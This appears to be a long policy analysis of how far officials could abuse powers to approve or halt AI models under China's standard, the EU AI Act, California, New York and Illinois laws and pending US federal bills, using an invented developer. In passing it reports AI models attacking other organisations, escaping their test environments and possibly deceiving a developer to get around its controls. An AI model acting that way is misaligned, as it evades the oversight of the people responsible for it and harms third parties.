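| Who makes the finding? | The developer tests first, then local and central officials |
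| What remedy follows? | Officials can withhold approval, order corrections or suspend a service; they can also have foreign services blocked |
| Who can review it? | The Measures provide no appeal, and China's courts answer to the Communist Party |

The standard contains more numbers than most safety laws, but they do little to limit officials. The 95 percent refusal rate is exact, yet someone still has to decide which questions belong in the question bank and which answers harm the national image. If a leader becomes a forbidden subject next month, the CAC can enforce the change without altering any threshold. In the invented case of Larch, numbers limited the secretary because the danger was also specific and independent laboratories made the finding.

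Officials also have discretion in enforcing the standard. Its translators at Georgetown University doubt that officials can enforce the stricter requirements while Chinese developers compete so fiercely and release models so quickly. If many companies fall short, officials can choose which ones to pursue.

### Severe risks

None of the 31 types of risk concerns a model that escapes human control. Instructions for making a weapon might count as content the law prohibits, but the standard doesn't require developers to test how much a model would help someone build one. Even for automatic control systems, the only listed risks are inaccurate or unhelpful answers. Developers must also check for back doors and, when a service runs critical infrastructure, match their security measures to the danger.

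Chinese officials address more severe dangers in other documents. A revised national framework for AI safety, published in September 2025, covers loss of human control and the misuse of AI to make weapons, but it is guidance and adds no requirements to the filing test. New binding rules on AI that imitates human companions took effect in July 2026, and the government's planning agency said that month that it was speeding up work on a general AI law. A broad law could make rules on severe risks as binding as those on political content, but for now China's most developed test for public chatbots mostly concerns the content of their answers.

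### What the comparison can support

Critics of AI regulation can fairly cite China as evidence that an approval system can control political speech, which Sacks predicted an American system would do. Officials don't need to ban individual answers, because companies train their models to pass the test. The effects can reach other countries because developers abroad build products on Chinese models.

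China is much weaker evidence that a safety law tends to turn into censorship, because political control was in Article 4 from the beginning and the system extended a censorship regime that already made internet companies police their users. Testing Dean Ball's prediction that a narrow regulator will widen its scope would require a country that began with a law about catastrophes and later used it against political speech. In the earlier inequality, China is better evidence about A, the harm that abuse would do, than about how much a safety law raises the chance of abuse.

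An equally important difference is that China has no independent courts. A Chinese developer can't expect a judge to rule that "harming the nation's image" is too vague, or that an official rejected its model for criticising the party. An American developer could make both arguments under the First Amendment, but it would have little else to rely on if Congress exempted approvals from ordinary judicial review, as it largely did with export controls.

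## The European Commission's powers under the AI Act

In the European Union, unlike in China, an AI developer can ask an independent court to annul an official's decision. But the officials who police the most capable models work for the European Commission, the EU's executive, which also negotiates trade deals and promotes Europe's technology industry. The AI Act of 2024 lets the Commission demand that a developer withdraw a model from the European market.

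### From a request for documents to a recall

Since 2 August 2025, the Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses a "systemic risk", its developer must also assess and reduce that risk. Article 88 gives the Commission the exclusive power to enforce these duties and requires it to entrust the work to its AI Office. The Commission could not use this power until 2 August 2026.

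| Article | What the Commission may do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | It needs them to assess compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, if necessary with access to source code | The information it has is insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Request compliance, risk mitigation, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | The request is "necessary and appropriate" |
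| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer broke the rules or refused a request, intentionally or negligently |

The word "request" in Article 93 is misleading, because Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that refuses. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the developer's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, the maximum would exceed €9 billion, as Christoph (2026) calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Developers with a turnover below €500 million risk a larger share of it, because the €15 million maximum applies to them. A company with a turnover of €100 million could lose 15 percent of it.

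Article 93 sets a looser condition for the Commission's most severe remedy than for risk mitigation. The Commission may request mitigation only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall has no such test, only the general requirement that a request be "necessary and appropriate". A court might well read the stricter test into that clause, since it would be odd if officials needed more evidence to ask for a better safeguard than to ask for a recall, although the drafters could have included the test and did not.

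### Which models, which dangers and which companies

The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that create systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. The Commission can change this number by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that it writes itself. It can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its test performance and number of users. If Larch, the invented developer from earlier, trained an efficient model with half the threshold amount of computing, the Commission could still bring it under the stricter rules. This flexibility addresses De Mooy's objection to fixed computing thresholds.

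"Systemic risk" is a broad term too. When enforcement began, the Commission's list included chemical and biological incidents, loss of control and cyberattacks, as well as "harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights", according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that current American frontier bills set high thresholds for catastrophe, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the European approach also covers violations of rights and environmental harm. Dwarkesh Patel's fear that officials could call an inconvenient model manipulative therefore has more basis in the European text than in most of the American bills. The Commission would have to defend such a finding under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects freedom of expression.

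The Commission also chooses whom to investigate, and must do so because its staff is limited. In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 employees, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

One published factor in that choice is whether a company has signed the Commission's voluntary code of practice, which sets out a way to comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral have signed it, but Meta has not. In its guidelines, the Commission promises signatories more trust and tells other companies to expect more requests for information, as Christoph explains. Like the White House's review, this puts pressure on companies to accept something voluntary. But the European code is public, and companies that refuse to sign can show in another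 way that they obey the law.

### The first requests

The AI Office describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred first tool, and says it may use its formal powers where these are not enough (European Commission, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*). It sent its first formal requests for information within a month of getting those powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets of requests.

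The Commission sent questions about copyright and training data to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries or taken part in the informal dialogues. The other set of questions concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. At a summit in Dublin in October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

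OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their models' attacks on other organisations before making them public. The AI Office judged the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). This sequence is reasonable for a regulator, because the companies had a chance to explain the incidents informally and the formal questions came before any penalty. No enforcement beyond these questions, such as a recall or fine, has been reported so far.

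The inquiry has already raised a dispute about whether the Act covers the attacks, since they happened during testing. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models that a company has put on the market. A Commission official replied that the Commission will not apply the rules to testing as such, but that the Act applies if a model escapes the test and affects the EU market (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*).

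The official's reading is attractive on safety grounds, since a model that escapes from a laboratory can do as much harm as one on sale. It fits the text less well, because the Act applies to developers "placing on the market" a model, which is hard to say of a model that has escaped. The Commission can avoid part of the problem by asking how the companies control the models they already sell in Europe. If it wants to punish them for the escapes themselves, a court will probably have to decide whether officials have widened the law by interpretation.

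### What can stop the Commission

Under Article 91, a request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, what the Commission wants, and by when. A request for access to a model must also give reasons. Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and hear its reply.

For other measures, Article 94 of the EU AI Act applies the procedural rights in an older EU product safety regulation. Officials must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before adopting it. If the matter is urgent, they may act before hearing the company, but must then hear it as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. This is better than the urgency exception that the Pentagon used against Anthropic, because officials must reconsider the measure after the hearing.

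A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model. Under Article 90, the alert must give facts and reasons. The Commission "may" then use its powers, but it can also ignore the alert or investigate without one. The panel can make it more embarrassing for the Commission to overlook a danger, but it cannot stop the Commission from pursuing a harmless model. The Commission also selects the panel's members. The AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before an evaluation, but the Board has no veto.

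Elected politicians have a stronger check on the thresholds. A delegated act changing them takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, where national governments vote, objects within three months. Either body can extend this period by three months, and either can revoke the Commission's power to make such acts. But an objection needs an absolute majority in Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council. The check also applies only to general rules, so neither body can veto the designation of one company's model or a request that the company withdraw it. A vindictive official would be most likely to act through these individual decisions.

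The Court of Justice of the European Union makes the final ruling on challenges to the Commission's decisions. It can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, and the risk of an increase may make some developers hesitate to sue. Under the EU treaties, it can also annul a binding decision on grounds that include "misuse of powers", which means using a power for a purpose other than the one the law intended. Executive capture involves almost exactly this. But companies seldom win on this ground, because judges require objective and consistent evidence that the improper purpose was the only or main one.

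It is usually easier to show that a measure was disproportionate. If Larch had a working repair for its model and the Commission demanded a recall anyway, Larch would have a good case. But a lawsuit does not automatically suspend the measure. Unless Larch persuaded the Court to suspend it, Larch would have to keep the model off the European market during the case, possibly for years.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

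The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The amendments left the Commission's powers over models unchanged. They concern AI systems, the products that people use, such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own models.

The AI Office now has exclusive authority over most AI systems built on a model made by the same developer or another company in its group. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, policing, border control and banking.

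In its new area, the Office can enter business premises, copy records, seal files and question staff. It needs a judge's permission for an inspection where national law requires it. The Office can charge a company that will not cooperate up to 5 percent of the company's average daily turnover for each day of delay. It can also close a case by making a company's promises binding, as the Commission already could for models.

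The Omnibus also added safeguards. Information from an investigation may be used only for the purposes of the AI Act, so the Commission should not be able to pass it to trade negotiators as a bargaining tool. The Office must publish any decision that finds a breach or accepts a company's promises. The articles on enforcement against models do not include an equivalent duty, although the Commission can add procedural rules.

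A company under investigation may see the Office's file, but not the Office's internal documents or its correspondence with national authorities. Regulators commonly keep such papers confidential so that staff can advise frankly. But evidence of a political motive would probably be in those papers. Anthropic's case against the Pentagon relied heavily on an internal memo and officials' emails, and a European developer might need a court order to see similar documents.

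If a national authority suspects that one of these systems breaks the law, it can ask the AI Office to act. The Office must say within four months whether it will act and, if not, explain why (Article 75). This is a useful check on inaction, but the authority cannot take over the case even if the Office's reasons are poor.

### A regulator inside the executive

The Omnibus also strengthened an older objection to the AI Office, that it lacks the independence required of national authorities. Article 70 of the Act requires those authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". The AI Office has no separate legal identity that could give it the same protection from the Commission's leaders, and Article 3(47) provides that references to the Office mean the Commission. By giving the Office exclusive control of some systems, legislators moved cases from authorities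 with a duty of independence to officials who answer to a commissioner.

Commissioner Virkkunen is responsible for "technological sovereignty", the policy of making Europe less dependent on foreign technology. AP describes this strategy as combining digital regulation with economic ambition. Her officials therefore enforce the AI Act against American developers while the Commission tries to help European ones catch up. The former US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar double role.

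There are good arguments for the arrangement. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, so a French president cannot lawfully order the AI Office to treat Mistral leniently. A national regulator might find it harder to resist pressure from a large local employer. Christoph adds that central enforcement avoids the uneven results of EU privacy law, which 27 countries enforce separately. Parliament can also dismiss the whole Commission, though it is unlikely to do so over the handling of one model.

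These protections are aimed at outside pressure and do much less if the Commission itself wants to protect a trade deal or a European company. An independent EU agency could keep the advantages of central enforcement without putting the same leadership in charge of both enforcing the Act and running trade and industrial policy, although the EU treaties limit how much discretion the Commission can give such a body.

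Different treatment of similar conduct would be a useful sign of bias. Nobody has shown that the Commission favours Mistral, and its safety questions to OpenAI and Anthropic followed incidents that those companies had disclosed. There would be much stronger grounds to suspect favouritism if a European model later escaped its test environment and the AI Office only held an informal conversation with the developer.

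### Pressure from Washington

The United States opposes much of the EU's technology law, mainly because the largest companies it affects are American. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". Researchers and campaign groups then urged the Commission to use its new AI powers "with confidence and resolve".

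This proves there was pressure, but not that it weakened enforcement. The clearest sign that it can is an earlier Google case. In September 2025, press reports citing unnamed sources said the Commission had postponed a fine over Google's advertising business because the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, was worried about a tariff agreement with the US. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later. If the reports are right, the delay was short, but a trade official influenced the timing of a law enforcement decision, which is the conflict of interest that critics of the AI Office worry about.

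The Digital Omnibus is weaker evidence. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027 or later. Many American companies welcomed the delay, but the official explanation is that technical standards were late and compliance was costing more than expected. Parliament and the Council also had to approve the change publicly. Even if American pressure influenced their votes, openly changing a law is different from quietly failing to enforce it.

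The Commission has replied that it will enforce the AI Act in full. A spokesman said so in September, adding that it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In Dublin, Virkkunen said the Commission was ready to take "all necessary steps" to make companies comply.

The requests to American developers, sent only weeks after Trump's threat, give that reply some support. They were also a low-risk way to show resolve, because a letter asking for documents is unlikely to start a trade dispute. A large fine or a demand to withdraw a leading American model could start one, and the Commission has not yet had to decide whether to take such a step under the AI Act.

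## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

None of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois lets an official order a developer to withdraw a model, so officials there will not face the decision that awaits the Commission. California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have prohibited the release of dangerous models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The laws that followed mainly require developers to report serious incidents and publish how they handle catastrophic risks, which leaves officials much less to decide.

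### How SB 1047 lost its regulator

SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. The version the state Senate passed in May 2024 would have put a Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology to review developers' annual certifications, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

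*SB 1047* (2024), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, shows that the division's planned powers had grown by June. From 2027 the division would have reset the computing threshold every year. From 2028 a developer would have needed a certificate from a division-accredited auditor before releasing a model. This came fairly close to a licensing regime, though the committee insisted it was not one. A governor who wanted to hold up Larch, the invented developer from earlier, could have pressed the division to withdraw the accreditation of Larch's auditor, even if no one had found Larch's model unsafe.

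By the end of August legislators had removed the division. The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) directed the state's Government Operations Agency to set the computing thresholds and write the audit rules, and required a nine-member board to approve both. The bill would cover a modified model only if the extra training cost more than $10 million, which partly answered Dean Ball's complaint that officials could extend the law to modified models at will. Board members were to take instructions from nobody, but whoever appointed a member could dismiss that member at any time, and the governor would appoint five of the nine.

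The final bill still prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction before any harm occurred, but could seek the main fines only after actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. An official could therefore have tried to stop a release under a fairly vague standard, but a judge would have decided after hearing both sides. That would have been a more orderly way to deal with the Fable jailbreak than Lutnick's letter.

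Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He accepted that the risks were real, but objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them, and that a small specialised model might be just as dangerous. The possibility that a later governor would misuse its powers was not among his main objections.

### What SB 53 leaves to officials

The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. It keeps the computing threshold of 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), these large developers must:

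- publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model;
- regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their own internal use of models;
- report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days, and tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

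They also may not punish safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general or a federal authority.

The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It requires a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. The definition doesn't cover misinformation or manipulation, so it would give an official who disliked a model's answers about tariffs little basis for action.

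An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators removed that power, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The Department of Technology now only recommends changes each year, and the legislature decides whether to make them. If Larch had revenue of $300 million, an attorney general who wanted to bring it under the heavier duties would have to persuade a majority in both chambers to change the definition.

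The same round of amendments removed mandatory audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The committee presents all these changes as answers to the concerns of opponents, who were mostly business groups. The lobbying that weakens a safety law can therefore also limit official discretion.

The main discretion left is whether to sue. Only the attorney general can bring an enforcement action, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). He or she has to judge whether a developer broke its own framework, missed a report or made a materially misleading statement about risk, and then convince a court. A statement made in good faith and on reasonable grounds is not a violation.

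### New York's office and Illinois's auditors

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It prohibited releases that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that it allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the bill much closer to SB 53. She signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

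New York gives officials more discretion than California does. Its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, funds it through charges on large developers, and lets it write rules, including new reporting and publication requirements. Developers must report incidents to the office within 72 hours, and the office may decide whether to share those reports with other government bodies.

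One clause resembles a licensing requirement, since it bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and anything else the office requires. But the act gives the office no express power to reject a statement because a model is dangerous, and the fine for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

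Illinois copied the disclosure clause and the 72-hour deadline, and added annual audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers, from 2028, to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether they have followed their published frameworks and the law's other transparency rules. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days.

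No Illinois official accredits or chooses the auditor, so nobody can use the audit to hold up a release in the way the early version of SB 1047 would have allowed. But the developer chooses its own auditor. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and safety researchers may lack auditing experience or independence. There are also few large frontier developers, so an auditor has a reason not to upset any of them.

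| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change which models are covered? | A state agency, with the board's approval | The legislature | The legislature | The legislature |
| Can officials add new duties? | Yes, for audits | No general power | Yes, for reporting and publication | No general power |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
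| Outside audits | Annual, under state rules | None | None | Annual from 2028 |
| Main maximum fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who can stop a dangerous release? | A court, at the attorney general's request | Nobody, under the act itself | Nobody, under the act itself | Nobody, under the act itself |

### The complaint that these laws are too weak

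Suppose Larch's framework says it will not release a model that helps untrained people make pathogens, but Larch releases one that does. California's attorney general could sue for up to $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of the minimum revenue for a company to count as large. The law would let Larch avoid this penalty by weakening its framework before the release, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

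Breaking SB 1047 would have cost much more. If Larch had spent $1 billion on computing to train the model, its first fine could have reached $100 million. In 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called risk assessments and a ban on extremely dangerous releases "the bare minimum that Californians should expect". A year later it said SB 53, which has no such ban, took a "very light-touch approach".

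The reporting duties also have a large gap. Most types of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. Nobody was physically hurt when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in 2026, so SB 53 would probably have required a report only if the models had also deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and clearly increased the risk of catastrophe. A regulator that wants early warning would most want reports of incidents like this.

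Anthropic supported SB 53 but said it would prefer federal rules, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. The law is a small burden for Anthropic, because it and other leading developers had already published frameworks voluntarily, and the law makes their competitors do the same. It is still useful, because a company can drop a voluntary framework when it becomes inconvenient, and a published framework lets employees, journalists and courts compare what the company did with what it said it would do.

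### The complaint that officials could still abuse them

Disclosure rules can also be used to apply political pressure. A 2022 California law required large social media companies to tell the attorney general how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and disinformation. Elon Musk's company X sued, and in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked those requirements as probable violations of the First Amendment. SB 53 is safer because it requires disclosures about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control instead of opinions. But New York's office can add reporting requirements, and a future superintendent might try to add political ones. A court would probably reject them as unrelated to the act's purpose, but Larch would have to sue first.

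The choice of department in New York is also a little worrying. In the *Vullo* case, the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, then superintendent of the same Department of Financial Services, had pressed insurers to cut ties with the group because of its support for gun rights. The AI office can't fine Larch very much, but the superintendent also supervises banks and insurers that may want to use Larch's models. If the superintendent privately suggested to them that the models were risky, it could cost Larch far more than $1 million.

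State attorneys general are usually elected, and they can use older laws alongside the new ones. New York's Executive Law 63(12) lets the attorney general seek an injunction against a business that repeatedly breaks the law. Letitia James, who had promised as a candidate to investigate Donald Trump, used it to sue his company in 2022. The RAISE Act leaves such remedies in place, so an attorney general might try to use 63(12) and the ban on operating without a disclosure statement to get a court order barring Larch from operating in New York. Larch could probably defeat the attempt by filing the missing statement.

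These dangers are real but fairly small, and most of them come from powers that state officials had before they regulated frontier models. In terms of the earlier inequality, SB 53 adds little to the chance of abuse and probably prevents only a modest amount of harm. That was a reasonable tradeoff while catastrophic risks were mostly hypothetical. It looks worse as models become more dangerous, because officials who lack an orderly way to stop a release may improvise, as the White House did with Mythos.

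### When Washington stops enforcing

State laws matter most when a president wants less enforcement. After *Slaughter*, he can dismiss the heads of many federal agencies and replace them with people who will leave a favoured developer alone, but he can't dismiss state attorneys general. To end enforcement in all three states, he would need the cooperation of three separately elected officials. Meanwhile, the states would still receive incident reports, and safety staff could still take concerns to state officials.

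Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois account for about 40 percent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the three states have essentially created a national framework. States have also shown that they will act, as eight did by suing OpenAI. The FTC was already investigating the company, so those states were not replacing an absent federal regulator.

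States offer much less protection when the federal executive attacks a developer. California could not have lifted the export order or the Pentagon's designation. State reporting systems might even help a hostile president, because Illinois expressly lets officials send incident reports to the federal government, and New York's office may send them to other government bodies. A developer's published test results could still help in court by making an invented safety justification harder to defend.

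The states also allow federal rules to replace their own. New York's office may accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own, and Illinois will accept a federal regime in place of its whole law if it is at least as strict and includes independent audits. State officials judge whether the federal rules qualify. If a later president weakened those rules, New York's office would have to withdraw its approval.

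The Trump administration wants to override state AI laws. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI legislation in 2025 but dropped it. In December the president ordered the creation of a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to restrict federal funding to states with "onerous" ones, as CSIS recounts. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would replace state laws. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, but Congress can, because valid federal statutes override state ones (preemption).

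There is a good case for a single set of rules. A developer now has 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York, and each additional state that regulates developers adds another attorney general who might pursue them for political reasons. California and Illinois accepted similar reasoning when they stopped their own cities from regulating frontier developers.

But if Congress replaced the state laws and gave enforcement to a single federal agency, a president could stop enforcement everywhere with one instruction to that agency. Congress could avoid this by setting a national standard that state attorneys general can also enforce, as it did for children's online privacy in 1998. That law has a loophole that an AI statute should not copy. While the FTC has a case against a company under the privacy rules, no state can start one against that company under the same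 rules, so a captured agency could protect a friendly developer by suing it first and pursuing the case slowly.

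## Federal bills that would let the government halt a model

The main US House bill on frontier AI, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), copies that loophole and widens it, because a federal lawsuit against a developer would also pause any state lawsuit already under way over the same violations. The bill also goes much further than the state laws by proposing to let the commerce secretary order a developer to stop releasing, using or even developing a model.

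Four other proposals for halting or holding back dangerous models are circulating in Congress. None of the five had become law by early December 2026, and any that this Congress does not pass will expire in early January and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. President Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) suggests that some sceptical Republicans may help them.

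### Three proposals that leave much undecided

Senate Majority Leader John Thune has been negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who thought it was the only AI safety bill with a chance before 2027. Less than three weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled. In November, Cruz said he hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk "in the next Congress" (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*).

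The senators were discussing a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. The developer would bear the first burden of proof. Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable, the question that matters most for official discretion. Dean Ball saw the same weakness in SB 1047's "reasonable assurance" standard.

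Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators also wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models. Developers could challenge a block in federal court, but the senators had not settled how much power the government would have or announced who could change the bill's thresholds.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. It would require developers of advanced AI to maintain a way to suspend or shut down their systems, including by cutting off users, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026) adds that developers would report incidents to the government and prepare responses ranging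 from a slowdown to a full shutdown. Its headline describes a government right to switch AI off, but these duties fall on developers. Lieu cited the June export control order as a reason for the bill and called the Commerce Department's use of an export law awkward.

Requiring developers to be able to shut down a model is different from letting the government order a shutdown. The requirement would make any later shutdown order easier to carry out, including an abusive one. But it would add little to the government's power over models that run on a developer's own servers, because Anthropic took two such models offline within hours in June without any such law.

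Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. Before deploying an advanced system, developers would have to give information about it to a new evaluation programme in the Energy Department. The programme would analyse the information and help produce recommendations for Congress, according to *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a favourable review by MIRI, a research institute that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. A draft from the office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, contains a similar programme with an "obligation to participate".

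The Hawley–Blumenthal bill holds a model back until its developer makes the required disclosure. Nobody has to find the model dangerous or prove to a judge that it is unsafe. An official who wanted to delay Larch, the invented developer from earlier, could abuse this seemingly small power by repeatedly calling its disclosure incomplete. A deadline for accepting or rejecting a disclosure would remove most of that risk.

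### How the FRONTIER Act would halt a model

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It covers models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict such a model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

The bill borrows California's scale of catastrophe, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It requires a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to such an incident by doing one of three things:

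- give help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- commit a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A model that criticises tariffs or helps people organise protests does none of these, so the bill addresses much of Dwarkesh Patel's complaint about vague terms. But the number 50 limits officials less than it appears to, because the definition sets no minimum probability. If officials think there is one chance in 10,000 that a model will help somebody kill 1,000 people, a secretary could defend either calling that a material risk or dismissing it.

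The word "imminent" also does little to limit this power. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this requires the risk to exist now, but the disaster itself could be years away. A court might give "imminent" its ordinary meaning instead, but courts usually follow a statute's own definitions. Congress could easily fix this by requiring that the harm be likely to occur before a normal rulemaking or lawsuit could prevent it.

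An order would go through these stages:

1. **Provisional order.** The secretary makes a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk, without needing a technical assessment. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard, unless the secretary explains in writing that there is no time.
2. **Hearing.** The developer has 10 days to request one, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The secretary has to share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it, but may also choose the hearing officer.
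3. **Final order.** The secretary makes a written finding with facts and reasons. The order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it any number of times by making a new finding.
4. **Judicial review.** The developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington. The court can set the order aside if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, but the order normally stays in force during the case.

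A developer that disobeys risks a fine of $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully disobeys risks up to ten years in prison.

The orders come with some good safeguards. Each must describe the danger and state what would end the restriction, and four congressional committees must receive a copy within three days. The secretary must answer a developer's request to lift an order within 14 days, and can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

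The largest gap is in the first 45 days, the longest a provisional order can last. No court may review that order until the secretary issues a final one, so if the secretary lets it lapse instead, the bill provides no ordinary review at all. The bill preserves claims that this part of the law, or the secretary's authority under it, violates the Constitution, but a retaliation claim challenges how the secretary used the power in one case. Judges tend to read limits on constitutional claims narrowly, so Larch might still get a hearing, but it would spend some of the 45 days arguing about whether it could have one.

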